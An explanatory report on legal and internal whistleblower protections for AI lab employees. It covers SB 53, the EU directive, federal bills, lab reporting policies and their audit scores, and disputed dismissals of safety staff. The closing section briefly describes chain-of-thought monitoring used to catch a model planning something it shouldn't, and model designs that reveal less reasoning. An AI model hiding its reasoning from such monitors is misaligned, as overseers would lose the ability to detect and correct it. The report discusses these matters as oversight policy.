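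The EU directive already covers contractors, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. But according to Kodama and Chen, it protects people whose contracts fall under EU law, so an American employee in San Francisco could report to the European authorities without having its protection at home. Google DeepMind's staff in London come under British law, which separately protects reports of danger to health or safety.

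### Four people she could tell

The table shows whether each law would protect the engineer with the leaky test environment if she worked where that law applies. The entries for New York and Illinois are general because the details of those laws differ.

| Law | Her manager | An attorney general | An outside evaluator | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | No, because the lab broke no law | No, for the same reason | No | No |
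| SB 53 | Yes, if she is risk staff and the danger is catastrophic | Yes, on the same conditions | No | No |
| New York and Illinois | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | No | No | No | No |
| EU directive | If she reasonably believes the lab breached the AI Act | The same, for a report to the competent authority | Only if the lab appointed it to receive reports | If she believes there was a breach and meets further conditions |
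| Federal bill (not in force) | Probably, subject to the "respond" wording | Probably, subject to the same wording | Probably not | No |

An employee's manager is the easiest person for her to tell, and SB 53 protects reports to a manager. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also offer an anonymous internal process. They must give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. If she accuses a director, that director doesn't receive the report. She needs only a good-faith belief to use the process, which is easier to show than the "reasonable cause" that the main protection requires.

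Section 1102.5 protects her less than she might expect, because it covers reports of a breach of law. If she tells her manager only that the environment is dangerous, she hasn't reported a breach, and the section doesn't forbid the company to dismiss her for it. She has reported one if she adds that the danger departs from the published framework and has good reason to think so. Two employees with the same worry could therefore have different rights because only one of them had read the framework.

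California's attorney general is a natural recipient for reports of catastrophic danger, since SB 53 names the office. The federal bill refers to "the Attorney General", which normally means the head of the US Department of Justice. A state attorney general's office should count under the bill's wider phrase, "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", but Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state officials explicitly. The nearest European equivalent is the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and runs an online reporting tool that it opened before the legal protection against retaliation took effect. Ganz and Koch write that the directive requires recipients to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. They consider such deadlines important because the main reason people don't report is that they believe nobody will act.

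None of the American laws clearly lists an outside evaluator as a recipient of reports, though an evaluator may understand the danger best. The federal bill protects reports to someone "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate. A consultant the lab hired to investigate problems might qualify, but an independent organisation with guest access probably would not. A lab could remove the doubt by naming the evaluator in its reporting policy or by adopting a contract clause like the one in the previous section. In Europe, a company may appoint an outside body to run its internal channel, and a report to that body would count as internal.

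In the United States, going to a journalist is the riskiest way for an employee to report a concern. SB 53 forbids agreements that prevent disclosure to the recipients it lists, and the public is not among them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, describes the law too broadly, as forbidding agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly. Bullock and Arnold (2025) support the federal bill in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* but acknowledge that it wouldn't cover disclosures to the press or watchdog groups either.

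The EU Whistleblower Directive protects some public disclosures. A person may go public if she has reported through official channels and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also go public without reporting first if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are likely to expose her to retaliation or do little about the problem. In every case, the disclosure must concern a breach of EU law. If the AI Act doesn't cover a lab's test environment, the directive won't protect a disclosure about it, even in an emergency.

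Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the federal bill, but exclude classified information. Two of them, Ganz and Koch, published an American best-practice guide the same month that advised against protecting public disclosure because such protection would be unprecedented. These positions are hard to reconcile, although the guide may reflect what Ganz and Koch think legislators will accept. The case for the amendment is strongest where officials have ignored a report, because without it the engineer would have to either stay silent or lose all protection by going public.

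### What she must prove, and what she could win

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. Suppose the lab dismisses the engineer two months after her report, and her manager's messages complain about both the report and a late project. Under SB 53 and the federal bill, she would have to show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, meaning one of the reasons, even if not the main one. The lab would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

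The federal bill takes this test from the airline whistleblower law. Sarbanes-Oxley uses it too, and in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) the Supreme Court held that an employee suing under that act doesn't have to prove that her employer intended to retaliate. She could win even if her manager sincerely thought he was dealing with a difficult colleague.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to go further by copying a California rule, SB 497, which presumes retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her report. The lab would then have to rebut that presumption. The EU directive also presumes retaliation but sets no fixed period. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer must justify what it did.

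SB 53's most useful remedy is temporary relief, which a court can order quickly if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab has retaliated. The court must consider the chilling effect on other staff, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the order keeps an engineer in her job, she also keeps her salary, vesting equity and visa while the case continues. The two lawyers in Bloomberg Government object that the law doesn't explicitly let employees recover lost earnings or compensation for distress. The law does provide for legal fees and leaves other state remedies available, but the engineer would have to establish that one of those remedies applied to her.

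The federal bill is more generous but slower. She would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. If she were on an H-1B visa, the most common kind for skilled staff, she would generally have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, so she might have to leave the country four months before she could go to court.

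Gitau and colleagues suggest two remedies for this. Courts could issue temporary orders like those in SB 53, and the government could let an employee stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. The permission would require only a credible showing of retaliation, because she might have left before she won her case.

Under the bill, an employee has to complain to the Department of Labor before she can sue, following the airline law's procedures, which set a 90-day deadline. She can then sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after she learned the relevant facts. Unless Congress clarifies how these deadlines fit together, the longer ones may help only people who complained within 90 days.

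The largest uncertainty in the bill is whether "back pay" includes shares, which one added sentence could settle. Gitau and colleagues think a court would probably let an employee recover vested equity and might count unvested equity, but they note that courts often treat such losses as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, the court held that stock options are not wages. For the hypothetical employee with $4 million of equity, restoring her shares as well as doubling her back pay would halve her expected loss.

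The remedies may also be too small to deter a lab. For a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, a $600,000 payout is one ten-thousandth of that expense. Gitau and her co-authors propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $100 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion, as well as prison sentences for managers who deliberately retaliate. Sarbanes-Oxley already made some retaliation a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but only when the victim has given a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. That provision wouldn't cover the engineer.

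The bill also makes waivers of a whistleblower's rights unenforceable. Unlike the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which covers securities reports, it doesn't prohibit labs from writing silencing agreements.

### How broad should protection be?

The best argument for narrow coverage is that a clear, limited law is easier to pass and harder to abuse. SB 53's history supports the first claim. California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators then narrowed SB 53 in several ways to address opposition, including by dropping mandatory independent audits. Some prominent critics of SB 1047 approved of the whistleblower provisions, and SB 53 became law.

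Narrow laws also protect trade secrets, but that is mainly a reason to limit who can receive reports, and it doesn't require a threshold of 50 casualties. A state attorney general is no more likely to pass a confidential report to a rival lab if it concerns 30 possible deaths than if it concerns 60.

A better argument for a high threshold is that officials have limited time and safety researchers disagree about many dangers. Bullock and Arnold expect that even the federal bill would not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms", and they seem to find this limit acceptable. The limit would exclude some sincere warnings, because the people most worried about advanced AI often fear things that no model has yet done.

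Supporters of broad laws reply that legislators can't list in advance all the ways a new technology will go wrong. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to decide whether such services were legal, and by then new ones with slightly different designs had appeared. No employee needed legal protection to reveal that people were sharing songs, because anyone could see it. The comparable facts at an AI lab may be hidden, and if an employee waits for courts to settle the law before reporting them, the harm may happen first.

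The two lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government would extend protection to reports about problems such as biased hiring software and harm to children's mental health. These problems affect many people, but a law that covered every social harm from AI would extend to policy disputes as well as concealed dangers. The Illinois and New York standard seems a reasonable middle position for the engineer's case, because it requires her to identify a real danger without estimating how many people it will kill.

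### Where the federal bills stand

Congress had not enacted the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by early December 2026, and the act has made little visible progress as a standalone bill. BillTrack50 (2025) lists the last action as its referral to the Senate's health and labour committee on 15 May 2025, the day it was introduced, and that entry had not changed a year later.

In June 2026, its sponsors Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but a Senate vote to open debate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still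 trying to add export controls to the year-end bill that month. The engineer can't rely on the amendment unless it appears in a text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Their control may not matter much for the whistleblower bill, which has had supporters in both parties from the start, but it could change related legislation.

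The third proposal is the draft Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for comment on 4 June without formally introducing it (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It combined rules for the largest models with whistleblower protections and a three-year limit on state regulation, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

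### Could Congress displace the state protections?

Accounts disagree about how far the June draft would override state law, which lawyers call preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft's wording could override three state laws on frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override the California and Illinois laws. The law firm's more cautious reading is safer for an employee, because courts would have to interpret the wording.

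As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Whistleblowing isn't one of those subjects, and the bill preserves generally applicable state law, which should include section 1102.5.

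Congress could still weaken section 1102.5 indirectly. The section protects an engineer who reports that her lab broke its safety framework, because SB 53 makes the framework binding. If Congress overrode SB 53's transparency rules without an equivalent replacement, section 1102.5 would remain in force, but she would no longer have a legal breach to report. If federal law imposed the same duty, the section would still protect her, because it also covers breaches of federal law.

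On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve stronger state laws and override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would suit whistleblowers better than a ceiling, but someone would have to decide which law is stronger. An engineer would want both the fast court orders that SB 53 offers to a small group and the larger payments that the federal whistleblower bill offers to a big one.

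The industry argues that companies need one set of rules across the country. This argument is stronger for technical reporting duties than for whistleblowing, because a lab with offices in ten states can comply with all ten whistleblower laws by not punishing people who report. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce a state bill that protects employees who disclose problems, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

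President Trump has tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so California's protections remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause displacing state law.

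### Claims and enforcement

According to the National Law Review, employees can sue under SB 53's whistleblower provisions, while the attorney general enforces the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. The law is less than a year old, and retaliation cases often take longer than that to reach a judgment. Many also end in private settlements, which leave no public ruling for other employees to rely on.

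From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed under SB 53, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. These will be the first official figures, but the report will contain only anonymous totals and omit anything that could identify an employee or reveal a trade secret. It will also miss most of what staff report, because it excludes concerns raised inside companies and reports to federal agencies.

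## Internal reporting channels: policy audits and staff surveys

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process but leaves most of its design to them. The design matters because most insiders report to their employer first. A bad channel can reveal who complained, warn the managers named in the complaint, and leave the problem unfixed.

### What a working channel needs

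Suppose the engineer with the leaky test environment learns that her manager knows about the hole and will run the tests anyway. She wants to report this without giving her name, but an investigator who can't ask her which server she means may have to drop the case. The channel therefore has to let her read and answer the investigator's questions while staying anonymous.

The person who receives an employee's report should be independent of her manager and preferably of the legal department. A company's lawyers act for the company, and those who read the report may later have to defend the company against her. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those a legal department handles, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

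Investigators also need enough technical knowledge to understand the problem the engineer reported, and the power to investigate an executive without an executive's approval. The engineer needs to hear what they decided, since she can't otherwise tell a slow investigation from none. If she thinks they got it wrong, she needs a way to reach the board. The company should also publish how many reports it receives, how they are resolved and how often employees face retaliation for making them, so that the next person can judge the channel by its record.

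### One report through OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), released in January, is the most detailed internal reporting policy that any leading lab has made public. It applies to employees, interns and contractors, and it covers safety concerns even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's earlier *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long, and the AI safety entry in its list of concerns covered violations of laws, regulations and company policies.

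If the engineer worked at OpenAI, she would normally start with her own team. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, because judging a concern can take a lot of context. It also asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether it came from good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. This could keep her from writing a report, because she may not know how thoroughly her superiors debated the hole, and a conscientious person could easily give them the benefit of the doubt.

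An OpenAI employee who persists with a concern can report it anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the Compliance team manages. OpenAI promises that it has no access to metadata that would identify her, and it can send her questions through the system. But if only four people knew about the problem, her manager could still guess that she reported it.

What happens next depends on whether Compliance treats her report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern.

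| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Target of two business days | No stated deadline |
| Who looks at it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance and relevant experts |
| What they ask | Whether somebody broke a law or policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
| Possible escalation | OpenAI's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
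| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | A message when the review ends |

OpenAI says the safety process is "not considered a formal investigation". If the reviewers find that the right people knew about the hole and accepted the risk, they can close the matter without deciding whether the hole is dangerous. There is a reasonable motive for this, since researchers disagree about risk in good faith and compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule them. But the engineer's complaint is that the right people decided badly, and a review of who decided may never address that. The relevant experts may even include those who built the environment, since OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest only in misconduct cases.

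An engineer who reports a safety violation at OpenAI can't be sure which process she will get. OpenAI classes an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework, as an example of a safety concern. She will rarely know whether her manager broke a rule on purpose. Because SB 53 can make a departure from the framework a breach of law, she would do well to cite the passage she thinks the lab has ignored and call the departure a suspected breach. That gives Compliance a reason to open a proper investigation.

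AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy gives an employee no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee if the review goes against her. She can still go to a government authority without telling OpenAI first, and the company directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. But it lists only public bodies as outside authorities, and it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct that colleagues should report.

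OpenAI forbids retaliation throughout, but its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wanted to get rid of the engineer would probably describe the retaliation as one of these. AIWI also doubts that she could enforce the company's promise in court, because her employment would usually be at-will. If she couldn't, she would have to rely on whichever statute covered her report.

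### What the other labs publish

The table shows what other labs had made public by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence. Where a company has not published its policy, the entries rely on what it told the institute.

| Company | Public document | Concerns covered besides breaches of law | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | Breaches of the framework; by its own account also loss of control and pressure to lower standards | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of the framework |
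| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | The same, by Google's account | Compliance, legal, HR, an ethics officer, board members or an outside party |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Breaches of its framework and catastrophic dangers, under a procedure still in development | An internal governance team, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk |
| xAI | None | None, by its account in late 2025 | Managers, HR and legal |
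| Mistral | Only a statement that a policy exists | Not public | Not public |

The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer. It does not grade Microsoft but names it among the large companies that are open about their internal systems, for instance by publishing yearly whistleblowing figures.

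Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaches of law and ordinary misconduct fell under other policies, which were not public at the time. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through software from the hotline company NAVEX, and outside research partners and evaluation organisations seem to be able to use it too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing the policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, since SB 53 took effect two weeks later, though the law requires only an internal process, not a public policy.

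Anthropic and Meta both send safety reports to people who help run the company's AI work. These people understand the technical issues and can act quickly, which is useful if a junior team made the mistake but not if an engineer is complaining about a release that the chief AI officer approved.

xAI's answers show how little outsiders learn from an unpublished policy. In mid-2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that HR oversaw whistleblowing, that investigations needed management's approval and that staff could not report anonymously. By the winter edition, as the Future of Life Institute recorded, it claimed independent investigations and anonymous reporting. Meanwhile its list of covered concerns had shrunk from four categories, including loss of control, to breaches of law alone. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or a different person may have filled in the form.

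### Reasons for keeping a policy private

The labs have said little about why they don't publish their policies. When the institute asked xAI in 2025, the company replied only that the policy applied to xAI employees. This answer doesn't address people who are deciding whether to work there. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta did not answer questions about publishing for Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* in December 2025. An AI company that AIWI did not name sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get the policies published.

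Transformer describes a more general fear among executives that staff might release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others made a similar argument when lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections. The fear is reasonable, but it concerns what employees disclose. A document that tells employees whom to contact and how long an answer will take contains no trade secrets, and it may keep some of them from going to a newspaper.

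Before Anthropic published its policy, an employee made a better argument against doing so. The employee wrote that a policy matters much less than whether the company follows it, and that preparing an internal document for release takes time and people may misread it. A company with a weak system could certainly publish an excellent policy, but publication let outsiders learn that OpenAI has a lighter process for safety concerns than for misconduct, which a job applicant may want to know before signing a contract.

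### How auditors score the policies

The institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of its whistleblowing policy. It took most of these from the EU Whistleblower Directive, guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce and ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems. It added several specific to AI, such as protection for people who report that a lab deceived outside evaluators. A company gets 0 wherever the institute has no information. These are the results for the five highest scorers among the American companies:

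| Group of features | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Training, records and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific protection | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

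The table separates companies that have told outsiders something from those that have told them almost nothing, but some scores are too doubtful for it to rank the top three. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI promises this in its policy. It gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no such channel in the same policy. Changing either score from one end of the scale to the other would move OpenAI's overall score by 0.25 points, almost the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. If both scores are wrong by that much, the errors cancel out.

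A larger problem is that Google earned its 5.6 mostly by answering a questionnaire. OpenAI's answers show the risk of relying on one, because readers could check them against a public policy. In 2025 the institute asked whether companies protected staff who went to regulators, journalists, civil-society groups or other outsiders after internal channels had failed. OpenAI chose the most generous answer, "Full", but added a note that its policy specifically protected disclosures to government agencies. Google also chose "Full" and added no note. The institute's 2026 edition gives Google 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media and OpenAI 5.

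In late 2025 Google reported that it acknowledged complaints within seven days and reached an outcome within 90, and that staff could go to regulators if it missed a deadline. In 2026 the institute gave Google 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback within three months. These scores are hard to reconcile with Google's earlier answers unless it changed them in between, and employees can't settle the matter by reading a public policy.

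All nine companies scored 0 for measuring whether their system works, for having an outsider certify it, and for watching for retaliation in the year after a case closes. OpenAI may contact people 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases, including those about retaliation and harassment, but its policy doesn't guarantee this follow-up for someone who reported a dangerous model.

With help from specialists including the convenor of ISO 37002, AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU directive and principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. It judged that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving the review, so the review may not have caused the changes.

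AIWI found, among other gaps, that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit to several duties under SB 53: monthly updates for the person who reported, quarterly summaries for directors and a yearly notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do all of this anyway, and must where SB 53 applies, but an employee who reads only the policy wouldn't know to expect it.

### What staff know about their channels

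Many employees don't find out that their company has a reporting system until it is too late, according to AIWI. In interviews the group conducted before August 2025, current and former lab staff often didn't know about, understand or trust the official channels. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about them. Another expected a report to lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

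AIWI doesn't say in its summary how many people it interviewed or how it found them. Staff who talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews can't show how common their views are. But they do suggest a kind of retaliation that would be hard to prevent with a policy. If a manager stops inviting an engineer to meetings after she reports a concern, Compliance can't easily prove that her report was the reason.

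The Anthropic employee who doubted the value of publishing gave a more favourable account. They remembered that a reporting mechanism existed but not what the internal link was called, and found the link by searching a list. It led to a two-page policy and an outside reporting site that staff could open from a personal device, even after leaving the company. The employee wrote that Anthropic treated the channel as a real option. This is one person's experience, but it covers how long it takes to find the form, which neither audit tested.

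AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. It covers what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. The main questions take five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. In June 2026 AIWI still described its report on the results as forthcoming.

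To keep out impostors, AIWI relies on its recruitment methods, trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and checks for inconsistent responses. The sample will still consist of volunteers. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the survey may not show which labs have the most trusted channels, and AIWI does not intend to rank them. AIWI also needs to make its privacy promises consistent. It says on the survey page that it collects no metadata, then says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might lead a wary employee to abandon it.

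Earlier evidence covers employees' concerns in general rather than the channels for reporting them. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant safety worries among workers at leading AI companies. Workers with these worries might still trust their company's hotline, or might never have tried it.

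The labs could survey their own staff about whether they feel able to raise safety concerns. The institute's standard for a healthy culture includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can do so without fear. Its 2026 entries don't record such a survey at any of the nine companies. A lab that ran one should report its safety teams' results separately, because a company could reach 70 percent even if most of its safety testers were afraid to speak up.

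### Who uses the channels, and what happens to them

A policy audit can't show whether employees have used the channel, whether investigators believed them, or whether those employees still work at the company. Evidence on outcomes comes mainly from other industries and is easy to misread. AIWI warns that 95 percent of SEC-documented retaliation cases involve people who first reported internally. But most whistleblowers report internally first, so most retaliation cases would involve such people even if internal reporting added no risk.

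The size of the extra risk depends on how many whistleblowers report internally first. AIWI gives a figure of 75 percent, from successful SEC cases. If that were true of whistleblowers generally, those who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. If the share were 95 percent, as the Society of Professional Journalists says, both groups would be equally likely to suffer it. Some difference is plausible, because an employer can't punish a report it never hears about. AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. It notes, for example, that the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* decision denies Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation to people who report only inside the company.

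Figures from the labs would be more useful than these estimates. In a review with METR, Anthropic informally shared some information about use of its channel, and its policy commits the company to ongoing monitoring and to internal and external reviews. When AIWI assessed the policy, it didn't know what Anthropic would measure or whether the company would publish the results. OpenAI's policy contains no performance measures for its system.

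Data on internal reports would be more useful if they showed how many reports were anonymous, how long they took to handle, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who gave their names were still employed a year later, compared with similar colleagues. The number of reports alone would be of little use, as with hotlines in other industries. A lab that receives only a handful of reports could combine several years' figures so that nobody could use them to work out who had complained.

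## Disputed dismissals of safety staff

AI labs don't publish how often people lose their jobs after raising a concern, so the public evidence of retaliation comes from individual disputes. The employer usually says it dismissed the person for another reason, often mishandling confidential information, and the employee calls this a pretext. Both can be partly right, since an employee may break a rule and also irritate managers who might otherwise have overlooked the breach.

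### Earlier cases at OpenAI and Google

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Izmailov had moved from that team to research on reasoning.

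On the Dwarkesh Podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and had shown three outside researchers a brainstorming document after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI treated that document as the leak. He also said the company told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him. *OpenAI #8*, a post on the blog thezvi, summarises the interview and cautions that it gives only his side. OpenAI later told the New York Times that the security concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Neither side has published a document that would resolve the contradiction. Even less information is public about Izmailov.

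In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a vice-president responsible for product policy who had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

Google has had similar disputes. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, left in December 2020 after an argument over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. If so, she broke Google's confidentiality rules by collecting evidence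 for a complaint. Anyone gathering proof for a complaint runs the same risk.

These few cases can't show which lab dismisses critics most often. OpenAI's staff post unusually freely on social media, so its disputes quickly become public. A lab whose staff kept quiet, or that paid them to do so when they left, could dismiss as many people and have a better reputation.

### What the three researchers were working on

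On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reprints the Wall Street Journal's fullest account of what happened.

All three wanted to keep the reasoning of AI models readable. Since late 2024 OpenAI has built reasoning models, which write out their working, or chain of thought, on an internal scratchpad before they answer. The chain of thought can reveal that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper that urged labs to preserve the chain of thought. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

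By the summer of 2026, people at several labs were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

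Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry, and METR brought in Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

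Greenblatt was therefore both an authorised investigator of one incident and an outside campaigner on how labs should design their models. An employee could be allowed to discuss the incident with him but forbidden to discuss parts of model design, and a single conversation could easily cover both.

All three were open about their opinions. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so, according to the blog thezvi. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent, and Wang had signed a petition for slower development. OpenAI tolerated such remarks for some time, which is evidence for its claim that it doesn't dismiss people for speaking out. But general warnings about AI may bother a company less than an internal campaign against a design it wants to use.

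### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

Security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of those chats were set to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

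Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny giving any to anyone outside OpenAI. Each reports a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
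| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access | The access itself was not a problem |

Wang says OpenAI gave her the email access for recruiting and ignored her request, made nearly a year earlier, to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September and reported it immediately. If the access wasn't a problem, OpenAI must have objected to something she did with it or to something else, but it hasn't said which.

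*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three and did not link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI's statement and Korbak's account of what he heard could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A manager who objected to Signal might have told Korbak that the problem was how he communicated with METR, while a spokesperson could say that contact with METR was not the problem.

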